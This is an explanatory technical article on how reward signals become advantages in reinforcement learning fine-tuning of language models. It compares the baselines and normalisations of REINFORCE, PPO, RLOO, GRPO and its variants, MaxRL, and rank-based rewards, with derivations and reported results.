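# Group-relative and absolute reward signals in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

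## How a reward becomes a training update

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. The model generates responses to prompts, a separate program or model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers first used this method at scale to fit chat models to human preferences, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the scorer is a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to assign a score to any single answer. Much recent work instead uses tasks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a short program can score the responses.

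Before using a score to update the model, almost every method compares it with a running average of past scores, a prediction of the model's score on that prompt, or the scores of other answers the model has just given to the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the last of these comparisons. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024), a paper on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, introduced the method, and DeepSeek later used it to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO is now close to a default. Researchers disagree about whether it makes a model quicker to exploit a faulty scorer, narrows the range of its answers, or distorts its confidence. Evaluating those claims requires knowing which part of the computation is relative and what it is relative to.

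### One prompt through one step

Given a mathematics problem $x$, the model being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A training step then runs as follows.

1. The policy writes $K$ responses to $x$, sampling at random so that they can differ. These responses form the group. Eight or sixteen is a usual size, though the *DeepSeekMath* team used 64.
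2. A verifier, meaning whatever program or model does the scoring, gives each response a reward $r_i$. The experiments in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) used about the simplest rule there is: 1 if the response contains the correct final answer, 0 otherwise.
3. The training program subtracts a baseline from each reward.
4. In some methods it also divides by a measure of spread. The result is the advantage $A_i$, a signed weight.
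5. The optimiser shifts $\theta$ to raise the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lower the probability of those with a negative one, each in proportion to the size of its advantage.

A real training step does this for a batch of prompts and averages the results. Each response is a string of tokens (words or fragments of words). When GRPO uses a single score per response, every token in a response receives the same advantage, including those in a mistake that the response later corrects.

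### The policy gradient, and why a baseline is harmless

The quantity to raise is the expected reward,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

A checker that returns 1 or 0 offers nothing to differentiate, so the gradient has to come through the probabilities. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$,

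$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is the policy gradient. The vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more likely, and the reward sets how far to move along it. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so a few samples give an unbiased estimate. Williams's REINFORCE algorithm (1992) uses this estimate. Textbooks often treat each token as a separate action. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue for treating the whole response as one action, as the formula above does, because the reward arrives only when the response is complete.

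Now subtract some number $b$ from every reward. The expected update changes by $b$ times the following quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one whatever the parameters are, so multiplying each response's log-probability gradient by the same $b$ adds zero to the expected update. An appendix to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives the same proof token by token. The proof requires only that $b$ does not depend on the response whose gradient it multiplies. It may depend on the prompt, the stage of training, or other responses drawn independently.

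A baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected value. Suppose a checker gave a reward of 101 for a right answer and 100 for a wrong one. By the argument above, the expected update is the same as for rewards of 1 and 0. But every sampled response, right or wrong, would be pushed strongly upward, and the effect of the one-point difference would become clear only after averaging over a huge number of samples. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 changes the weights to +0.5 for right answers and −0.5 for wrong ones.

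The group mean does not quite meet the condition, since each response's own reward is part of it. The leave-one-out mean, which averages only the other $K-1$ rewards, does. This is the baseline in REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to preference tuning. The discrepancy turns out to be trivial. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the two-line proof that for every response

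$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{K-1}{K}\Big(r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j\Big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the group mean. Including a response in its own baseline therefore shrinks every advantage by the same factor, 7/8 for a group of eight, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

### Three choices that share the word "relative"

A method can be relative in what its reward measures, what it subtracts from that reward, or what it divides by, without being relative in the other two. Descriptions of these methods tend to conflate the three.

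An absolute reward depends only on the prompt and the response. A correctness checker gives an absolute reward, and so does a reward model, which is trained on comparisons but scores each response by itself. A comparative reward also depends on the other responses in the group. For example, it may be based on a response's rank or on how many pairwise contests it wins.

The baseline proof assumed that the other responses' rewards do not depend on the response in question, but with group-dependent rewards they do. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that the expected update then follows the gradient of a response's own reward plus $\alpha$ times its effect on the other responses' rewards. Raising the group's average reward requires $\alpha=+1$. Subtracting the group mean or the leave-one-out mean gives $\alpha=-1/(K-1)$, so training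 favours responses that lower the others' rewards.

The paper's smallest example has two answers of quality 0.8 and a bonus that triples the reward when the answers differ. Two different answers earn 2.4 each and two identical ones earn 0.8 each. In both cases each reward equals the mean of its pair, so the advantage is zero and the bonus has no effect on the update. With an absolute reward, the extra term is constant and drops out, so the classical argument still holds.

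The amount subtracted from the reward can be a moving average of past rewards, a learned value, the leave-one-out mean, the group mean or the batch mean. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, uses a learned value. It trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the response's final reward at each token. Shao and colleagues designed GRPO largely to remove this network, which takes memory and computation and is hard to train when only the last token receives a score. Ahmadian and colleagues also doubted its usefulness. In their preference-tuning experiments, plain REINFORCE-style policy gradients beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. They argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible continuations, so there is less noise to suppress than in the robotics and game-playing problems PPO came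 from.

All of these baselines move as the policy improves. An accurate value model's estimate at the start of a response would match the mean of a very large group, since both estimate the current policy's expected score on that prompt. A policy that always solves a problem therefore gets an advantage near zero for solving it again under both PPO and GRPO. With the batch mean as the baseline, however, a correct answer to a trivially easy problem still gets $+0.5$ if half of all responses in the batch are right. For a large batch, these updates cancel in expectation within the prompt, by the argument above, but they add noise.

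Advantages can be left undivided, or divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards or by the standard deviation over the whole batch. Dividing every advantage in the batch by the same number only changes the step size, but a divisor that differs between prompts gives some prompts more weight than others and so changes the training objective. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *REINFORCE++* that dividing by the group's standard deviation biases the advantage estimate because that standard deviation depends on the rewards it rescales, whereas the standard deviation over a batch of a thousand or more responses is nearly constant.

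GRPO with a correctness checker therefore combines an absolute reward with a relative advantage. The checker scores each response independently of the others in its group, so a wrong answer gets 0 even when it is the best of eight wrong answers. The group determines how much that score counts in the update. A method that rewards rank would still reinforce the highest-ranked of those eight wrong answers.

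### The formulas side by side

In the table, $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its group, and $m_B$ and $s_B$ are the mean and standard deviation over the batch.

| Method | Advantage of response $i$ | Subtracts | Divides by |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $r_i-b$ | a constant or moving average | nothing |
| PPO | $r_i-V(x,y_{i,<t})$ at token $t$ | learned value | nothing |
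| RLOO | $r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$ | mean of the other responses | nothing |
| GRPO | $(r_i-\bar r)/\sigma$ | group mean | group standard deviation |
| GRPO without the standard deviation (Dr. GRPO) | $r_i-\bar r$ | group mean | nothing |
| Batch normalisation (REINFORCE++) | $(r_i-m_B)/s_B$ | batch mean | batch standard deviation |

The PPO row shows the simplest setting. Implementations often blend in the value model's predictions at later tokens, and many standardise the advantages over the batch afterwards. In practice, GRPO and REINFORCE++ add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, makes a second change that the table leaves out. Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response, which dilutes the penalty on a long wrong answer. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead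 of the response's length. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) class PPO (in the simple form above) and RLOO as unbiased, GRPO without the standard deviation as proportional to an unbiased estimate, and standard GRPO as biased.

Hu and colleagues also offer a mixed version, which subtracts the group mean and then divides by the standard deviation over the batch. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, reached the same combination after re-running the competing recipes on one code base with 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. They point out that the original papers contradict one another on both the baseline and the divisor, and suspect that this is due to differences in data, starting model and experimental settings.

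The choice may barely affect accuracy over a short run. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports 80-step runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school arithmetic problems, with variants that included dividing by the group mean. Only Dr. GRPO beat standard GRPO on both random seeds, with accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 against 0.526, and its average margin was smaller than the gap between the seeds. However, 80 steps is very little training, and accuracy may not reveal a change in variety or calibration.

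GRPO also uses PPO's clipping, which matters when the optimiser takes several gradient steps on the same batch. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion in the direction its advantage favours, that token stops contributing to the update. On the first step no probability has changed yet, so the update is the plain policy gradient.

The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. RLOO and PPO normally subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many reasoning runs now omit it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives the usual justification, which assumes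 that the reward rule is sound: a learned reward model becomes unreliable as the policy drifts from the text the reward model was trained on, but a rule-based reward does not.

### Eight responses, worked through

Suppose $K=8$, rewards are 0 or 1, and the checker accepts exactly one response. The group mean is $1/8$, so the accepted response has a mean-centred advantage of $1-0.125=0.875$ and each rejected one has $-0.125$. When $k$ responses are accepted, the population standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{k(K-k)}/K$, which here is $\sqrt7/8\approx0.331$. Dividing the mean-centred advantages by this gives group-normalised advantages of 2.65 for the accepted response and $-0.38$ for each rejected one.

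If the checker instead accepts seven of the eight responses, each accepted response gets 0.125, or 0.38 after dividing by the standard deviation, and the rejected one gets $-0.875$, or $-2.65$.

| Accepted out of 8 | Mean-centred: accepted / rejected | Group-normalised: accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 / −0.125 | 2.65 / −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 1 / −1 |
| 7 | 0.125 / −0.875 | 0.38 / −2.65 |
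| 8 | 0 / – | 0 / – |

Other papers' figures may differ slightly from these because some papers define GRPO with the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of the squared deviations by $K-1$ instead of $K$. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) is one example. With that definition, the 2.65 becomes 2.47. The two versions differ by a factor of $\sqrt{K/(K-1)}$, which is about 7% for a group of eight and negligible for large groups.

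When all eight rewards are the same, their standard deviation is zero and implementations set every advantage to zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt in that step. This is common. Koyluoglu had an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempt 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each. It got 51.4% of them either right every time or wrong every time. Bay and Yearick compute a corresponding figure of 44% for groups of eight, using recorded solve rates on another large problem set.

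A baseline from outside the group would still produce an update when every response fails. With a moving average of 0.4, eight failures would each receive an advantage of $-0.4$, and the optimiser would lower the probability of all eight. This helps if the policy has some small chance of success, because lowering the probability of the sampled failures leaves more for all other responses. If the policy has no chance of success, the updates cancel on average and add only noise.

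In the group with one success, that success has an advantage of 2.65 and the seven failures have advantages of only 0.38 in magnitude, compared with 1 for every response in an evenly split group. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes division by the standard deviation as giving nearly decided prompts larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is true only of the one response that differs from the rest. Bay and Yearick show that, for 0/1 rewards, the whole group's update equals a contrast between the accepted and rejected responses, multiplied by $\sigma$ under GRPO and by $\sigma^2$ without the division. For the same contrast, a group with one success therefore moves the policy 0.331 units under GRPO, and an evenly split group moves it 0.5. Without the division, the figures are 0.109 and 0.25. The evenly split group has the larger update either way, but the division raises the lopsided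 group's update from 44% of the even group's to 66%.

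## What dividing by the group's spread changes

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the quantity that training maximises, because the standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt. The new quantity has a simple formula when every reward is 0 or 1.

### The objective behind each scaling

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy's response to a given prompt earns a reward of 1. This is also the expected reward on that prompt, so plain policy-gradient training raises the average of $p$ over the prompts. In a very large group, the mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing all of a prompt's advantages by some number divides its expected update by the same number, which gives

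$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mean-centring only:}\quad & \nabla_\theta\, p\\
\text{then dividing by the standard deviation:}\quad & \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\; 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\\
\text{or dividing by the mean:}\quad & \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p}=\nabla_\theta \log p
\end{aligned}$$

Mean-centring therefore maximises the average of $p$, standard GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, and dividing by the group mean maximises the average of $\log p$. Davis and Recht (2025) derive all three objectives in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* and add that dividing by the variance would give something close to the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

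All of these functions increase with $p$, so a higher success rate on any single prompt is an improvement under each of them. They differ in how much weight they give to gains on different prompts. Suppose an update could raise the success rate either from 50% to 51% on one prompt or from 1% to 2% on another. Mean-centring gives the two gains equal weight. Standard GRPO gives the gain on the hard prompt about 4 times as much weight, and division by the mean gives it 35 times as much. A gain from 98% to 99% also gets about 4 times as much weight as the gain from 50% to 51% under GRPO, but only half as much under division by the mean. GRPO thus favours both very hard and very easy prompts, an effect that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* named "question-level difficulty bias".

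The small groups used in practice limit this effect. Davis and Recht also derive the exact weights for a finite group of $K$ responses. For a given response, $s$ is the number of correct responses among the other $K-1$, and the gap is the advantage the response would receive if correct minus the advantage it would receive if wrong. The expected update is $\nabla_\theta\, p$ times the average gap over the possible values of $s$. With mean-centred advantages, the gap is always $1-1/K$. Under GRPO with $K=8$, it is 2.65 when $s=0$, about 1.77 when $s$ is 3 or 4, and 2.65 again when $s=7$. For this group size, the weight on $\nabla_\theta\, p$ therefore cannot exceed 2.65 however hard the prompt is, whereas the weight in the large-group formula grows without limit as prompts get harder.

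The table compares the results of this calculation for groups of eight with the large-group limit. Each entry is the weight on $\nabla_\theta\, p$ relative to its weight for a prompt that the policy solves half the time.

| Chance of success | Mean-centred | Divided by standard deviation, $K=8$ | Same, very large group | Divided by mean, $K=8$ | Same, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.41 | 5.03 | 3.42 | 50 |
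| 5% | 1 | 1.33 | 2.29 | 3.04 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 1 | 1.33 | 2.29 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Bay and Yearick calculate how large a group must be for the GRPO update to come within 5% of its large-group limit. A prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11 responses, and one with a 5% success rate needs 69. They also estimate that on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, very easy and very hard problems contribute 13.9% of the gradient without the division and 24.7% with it.

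Bay and Yearick's formula for the update from a single group also holds for very large groups. For a given contrast between correct and incorrect responses, the update has size $p(1-p)$ with mean-centring and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ under GRPO. Evenly split prompts therefore move the policy most in both cases, even though GRPO gives them less weight. Dividing by the mean instead gives an update of size $1-p$, so the hardest prompts get the largest updates.

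### Whether the choice of objective should matter

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$ itself. With a single prompt, maximizing any of them is the same problem. With many prompts, the optimum under every function is a success rate of 1 on each prompt, provided the policy is flexible enough to solve them all. Davis and Recht compare the dispute over GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the best choice varies with the task and neither has "magical properties".

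*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the case for $\log p$. Maximising the logarithm of the probability of the right answer is how developers train most predictive models when they can differentiate that probability directly. The paper expands the logarithm as

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, called pass@$k$, is $1-(1-p)^k$. So the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The paper's method, MaxRL, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by that mean. A group of $K$ responses then gives an unbiased estimate of the first $K-1$ terms. Under RLOO a larger group only reduces noise, but under MaxRL it also brings the objective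 closer to $\log p$.

One of the paper's experiments shows how much this can matter when the starting success rate is very low. The team trained an image classifier on ImageNet by treating its predicted label as a response and giving a reward of 1 if the label was right. Here, maximising $\log p$ exactly is ordinary supervised training. REINFORCE with a baseline made almost no progress even with very many samples per image, while MaxRL with enough samples closely matched supervised training. Davis and Recht's argument that the objectives share an optimum still holds, but REINFORCE stayed far from it. The objective matters to the extent that training stops before the policy solves every prompt, because the weights then determine which prompts improve.

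Dividing by $\sigma$ also changes the effect of the KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses an idealised GRPO in which each round fully maximises the group-normalised reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, and then recomputes the advantages. In a large group, a correct response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and an incorrect one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so the gap between them is $1/\sigma$. The best policy for that round multiplies the reference model's odds of success by $e^{1/(\beta\sigma)}$. With mean-centring alone, the gap is 1 and the odds are multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. Dividing by $\sigma$ therefore has the same effect as replacing $\beta$ with $\beta\sigma$, which loosens the penalty most on prompts that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves.

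Mroueh proves that GRPO's success rate settles above the reference model's. With a penalty weight of $\beta=2$ and a reference model that succeeds 20% of the time, Mroueh's formula gives a final success rate of about 41%, compared with 29% when advantages are only mean-centred. With $\beta=0.1$ both rates exceed 99.9%, so the difference matters only when the penalty is strong.

### Too little advantage for correct answers to hard prompts?

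Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, report that correct answers to hard prompts get too little advantage, which looks like the opposite of an upweighting. They compare each mean-centred advantage with an ideal value, $r-p$, which uses the true success probability $p$ instead of the group mean. Over all groups, the group mean is an unbiased estimate of $p$. However, groups whose rewards are all equal produce no update, so they consider only mixed groups.

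On a hard prompt, a group is mixed only if the policy happens to produce at least one correct response. If $p$ is 5%, the mean reward in mixed groups of eight averages 15%, and no mixed group has a mean below 12.5%, since at least one of its eight responses succeeded. Every mixed group therefore overestimates $p$ when $p<1/K$, and every response in it gets an advantage below the ideal value. Assuming groups of at most eight and success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, Yang, Chen and colleagues calculate that the advantage is too low more than 63% of the time when $p$ is below 0.5, and more than 78% of the time when it is below 0.25. On easy prompts the error reverses, and wrong answers get too small a penalty.

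This has less effect on training than the paper's title suggests. At $p=0.05$ and $K=8$, a correct answer has an ideal advantage of 0.95 and receives 0.83 on average. That is 7/8 of the ideal, the harmless constant ratio of mean-centred advantages to RLOO's. Leaving out the all-wrong groups doesn't affect the average for correct answers, because those groups contain none, but it does affect the average for wrong answers, which is $-0.145$ in the mixed groups instead of the ideal $-0.05$. Wrong answers in the all-wrong groups get 0, which offsets the excess. Across all groups, the expected update is 7/8 of $\nabla_\theta\, p$ on hard and easy prompts alike. The paper states that its result applies only to the mixed groups.

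Yang, Chen and colleagues also prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the shortfall. For the same prompt, the ideal group-normalised advantage of a correct answer is $\sqrt{0.95/0.05}=4.36$, but the actual advantage averages 2.35 in groups of eight, or 54% of the ideal. Bay and Yearick get the same 54% for the fraction of the large-group update that a group of eight delivers. At $p=0.05$, the division raises the weight of a hard prompt relative to an evenly split one by a factor of 1.33 in groups of eight, compared with 2.29 in a very large group.

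As a remedy, Yang, Chen and colleagues keep a running estimate of the policy's overall accuracy and use it to enlarge the advantages on hard prompts and shrink those on easy ones. This improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. But the improvement does not show that estimation bias was the problem, because shifting weight towards hard prompts could help for other reasons, as it does in MaxRL.

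### Groups with equal rewards

When all the rewards in a group are equal, the policy has nothing to learn from them. The chance of this is $p^K+(1-p)^K$. For a group of eight, it is below 1% at $p=0.5$, but 66% at $p=0.05$ or $0.95$, and 92% at $p=0.01$.

At very low success rates, whether groups contain both right and wrong answers matters far more than the choice of scaling. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, the 1-billion-parameter base model solved only 0.08% of grade-school problems without worked examples in the prompt, which would make 99.4% of groups of eight entirely wrong. Adding three worked examples raised its success rate to 18.3%, at which about 80% of groups would be mixed. The paper used the three-example prompt to compare scalings because, without it, they would have differed on almost no groups.

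DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a 2025 variant of GRPO, samples extra prompts and discards groups whose responses all receive the same reward, so that every group in the batch contributes to the gradient. Mistral used the same filter for its first reasoning model, described in *Magistral* (2025), because groups with zero advantage shrink the gradient and make it more sensitive to noise. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports better final performance when the batch counts only the groups that contribute. The filter leaves the advantages in the remaining groups unchanged. If training draws replacement prompts at random, the relative weight of hard and easy prompts also stays the same, and the main benefit is a larger effective batch. The filter requires extra computation to generate the responses it discards.

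As models improve, they solve more of a fixed training set on every attempt. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tested the extreme case by training Qwen3 models only on problems that the starting model had solved eight times out of eight. Standard GRPO still raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 35.8 to 38.7 for a 4-billion-parameter one, presumably because fresh samples sometimes failed. The averages rose to 31.5 and 41.2 when the researchers replaced two of the eight responses with wrong solutions, which they obtained by instructing the policy to answer incorrectly.

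They also tried adding imaginary zero rewards when computing the group's mean and standard deviation. With two zeros, eight correct responses have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so each gets an advantage of $+0.5$. This worked poorly on the larger model, where the average fell to 32.9 with two zeros, below the untrained model, and reached only 35.9 with three. On the smaller model, three zeros gave 30.7, better than standard GRPO. A non-zero advantage is evidently not enough, because when every response gets the same positive weight, the update doesn't distinguish better responses from worse ones and just reinforces whatever the policy produced.

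### The size of reward gaps

Multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, does not change the group-normalised advantage $(r_i-\bar r)/\sigma$. If one response in a group of eight scores 0.51 and the rest score 0.50, the advantages are therefore 2.65 and $-0.38$, the same as for one correct answer with reward 1 among seven wrong ones with reward 0. Without the division, they would be 0.00875 and $-0.00125$, a hundredth of the undivided advantages for rewards of 0 and 1. The constant that implementations add to the divisor makes a difference only when $\sigma$ is about as small as that constant.

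With a strict right-or-wrong checker, this invariance has no effect because the reward gap is always 1. It matters when rewards have several parts or take graded values, and it can then also amplify noise in nearly equal scores. Mistral's reward scheme, for example, gives 0.1 for correct formatting, another 0.9 for a correct answer, and 0.1 for staying in one language. Suppose all eight responses in a group are wrong but well formatted, and four of them earn the language bonus. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would give those four an advantage of $+1$ and the others $-1$, the same as if four had solved the problem and four had failed. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch would keep the language difference at one ninth the size of the correctness difference.

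*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* applies the invariance to a checker that flips its verdict with probability $\epsilon$. The expected reward is then $(1-2\epsilon)$ times the true reward plus $\epsilon$, and the paper concludes that GRPO's division cancels the factor $(1-2\epsilon)$ exactly. This is wrong because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, which are still 0s and 1s. At $p=0.5$ their standard deviation remains 0.5, while the average reward gap between correct and incorrect responses shrinks from 1 to $1-2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the expected update in a large group falls to 80% of its noise-free size at $p=0.5$ and to about 50% at $p=0.05$, where false acceptances also increase the standard deviation.

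The optimiser removes some differences in reward scale by itself. Most GRPO training uses AdamW, which divides each parameter's averaged gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. If all rewards become 100 times larger, both quantities grow a hundredfold and the step stays the same. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a general formulation of GRPO-style methods. The result holds only if there is no KL penalty, since larger rewards would outweigh a fixed penalty, and if the small constant in AdamW's divisor is negligible. That constant is $10^{-8}$ by default in PyTorch, but some reinforcement learning code uses $10^{-5}$, which may be comparable to small gradients.

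AdamW cancels only a scale that all prompts share. It applies the same running averages to the combined gradient of all the prompts in a batch, so a divisor that differs between prompts still changes how much each prompt contributes to the update. Under Fontana and colleagues' conditions, dividing by a stable batch standard deviation should therefore be nearly equivalent to not dividing, unlike dividing by each group's standard deviation.

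### Effects on accuracy

Most direct comparisons find small differences in accuracy. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, training on competition mathematics and testing on five benchmarks. Accuracy was about the same, and Dr. GRPO's main benefit was much shorter incorrect responses. The comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because Dr. GRPO also treats response length differently, and that difference is the likelier cause of the shorter responses.

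Mistral's team isolated the effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation by comparing it with normalising over a minibatch and with no normalisation. They found no significant difference in benchmark performance or in the growth of response length, and chose minibatch normalisation. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* tested the same three options and also chose the batch version, describing it as theoretically sound and "marginally better".

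In the 80-step runs of *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, the average accuracies of the four variants ranged from 0.497 to 0.537, and two seeds of the same variant differed by as much as 0.018. The standard run had only one seed at that length.

Data selection may explain some of these null results. Weighting prompts by difficulty has little effect if the prompts are similarly difficult, and Mistral's team had filtered for similar difficulty. They sampled 16 solutions per problem, removed the problems that the model never solved or solved too easily, repeated the process with a stronger model, and kept 38,000 of the initial 699,000 mathematics problems. If all success rates lay between 20% and 80%, GRPO's largest weight would be only 25% higher than its smallest when groups are large. However, the filtering cannot keep success rates in that range for the whole run, because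 the policy keeps improving.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on either 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard problems, with eight responses per prompt, and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. Starting from batch normalisation, they removed the division by the standard deviation. This made training more stable and improved accuracy on the easy data, where the policy soon answered almost everything correctly and the standard deviation became small. It made little difference on the hard data, where rewards remained varied. They attribute the easy-data result to the shrinking divisor, which inflates the gradients. This explanation is compatible with Fontana and colleagues' proof, because AdamW would cancel a constant inflation but its running averages lag behind one that grows during the run. In a separate comparison with the group mean as the baseline, dividing by the batch standard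 deviation clearly outperformed dividing by the group's.

The largest differences come from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, whose experiments ran much longer. In one, a 3-million-parameter model trained on a million different mazes for 9,000 steps, with 4 to 128 attempts per maze. RLOO with 128 attempts did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. In another, a 360-million-parameter language model trained for 50 epochs on grade-school mathematics. RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 epochs. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but overtook them at about 30 epochs and ended higher.

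The team then trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks, and its advantage was larger with many attempts per problem. When a perfect verifier selected the correct answer, sampling from the MaxRL models was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as sampling from the GRPO models.

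These results are compatible with the 80-step runs, in which dividing by the mean brought no benefit. Those runs used 32 problems per step, so they covered only 2,560 of their 6,400 training problems, less than half an epoch. MaxRL took about 30 epochs to pull ahead on the same benchmark, though with a smaller model. The choice of scaling thus seems to matter most in long runs and on data that include many prompts the policy almost always or almost never solves. However, the evidence for long runs comes mainly from the paper that proposed MaxRL. That evidence supports dividing by the mean but does little to show whether dividing by the standard deviation is better than not dividing at all.

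### Which scaling developers use

Of the ten group-based methods whose formulas Fontana and colleagues list, all from 2024 or 2025, six divide by the group's standard deviation. These include the original GRPO, DAPO, GSPO from Alibaba's Qwen team, and CISPO, which MiniMax introduced with its M1 model. Dr. GRPO does not divide by it, and DeepSeek, which introduced the division with GRPO, dropped it from the version used for its V3.2 model in December 2025. Mistral's recipe and the one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* use the group mean as the baseline but compute the divisor over many prompts. This keeps the comparison between responses to the same prompt but removes the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts.

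## Rewards based on ranks and pairwise comparisons

Many tasks, such as writing an essay or a summary or generating an image, have no answer checker. Their scores come from a reward model or from a language model acting as a judge, and the scale of these scores is largely arbitrary. A reward model learns only which of two answers people preferred, so adding ten to all its scores would fit the training data equally well. Several methods therefore discard the scores and base the reward only on how the responses in a group rank against each other.

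### From scores to ranks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, used pairwise comparisons to train an image generator. For each prompt, a training step runs as follows.

1. The policy generates a group of $K$ images.
2. A model trained to compare images looks at every pair and picks the better one. A group of eight has 28 pairs.
3. Each image's reward is its win rate, the share of its $K-1$ comparisons that it wins:

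$$w_i=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf 1(y_i\succ y_j).$$

4. The win rates take the place of scores in GRPO's usual formula.

*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), which starts from a ranking instead. When there is no checker, the response in place $r_i$ gets a reward of $(K-r_i)/(K-1)$, which is 1 for the best response and 0 for the worst. That response ranks above $K-r_i$ of the other $K-1$, so its reward equals its win rate unless the pairwise comparisons contradict one another, for example when the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The ranking can come from sorting an ordinary reward model's scores or from a model that reads several responses together and outputs their order.

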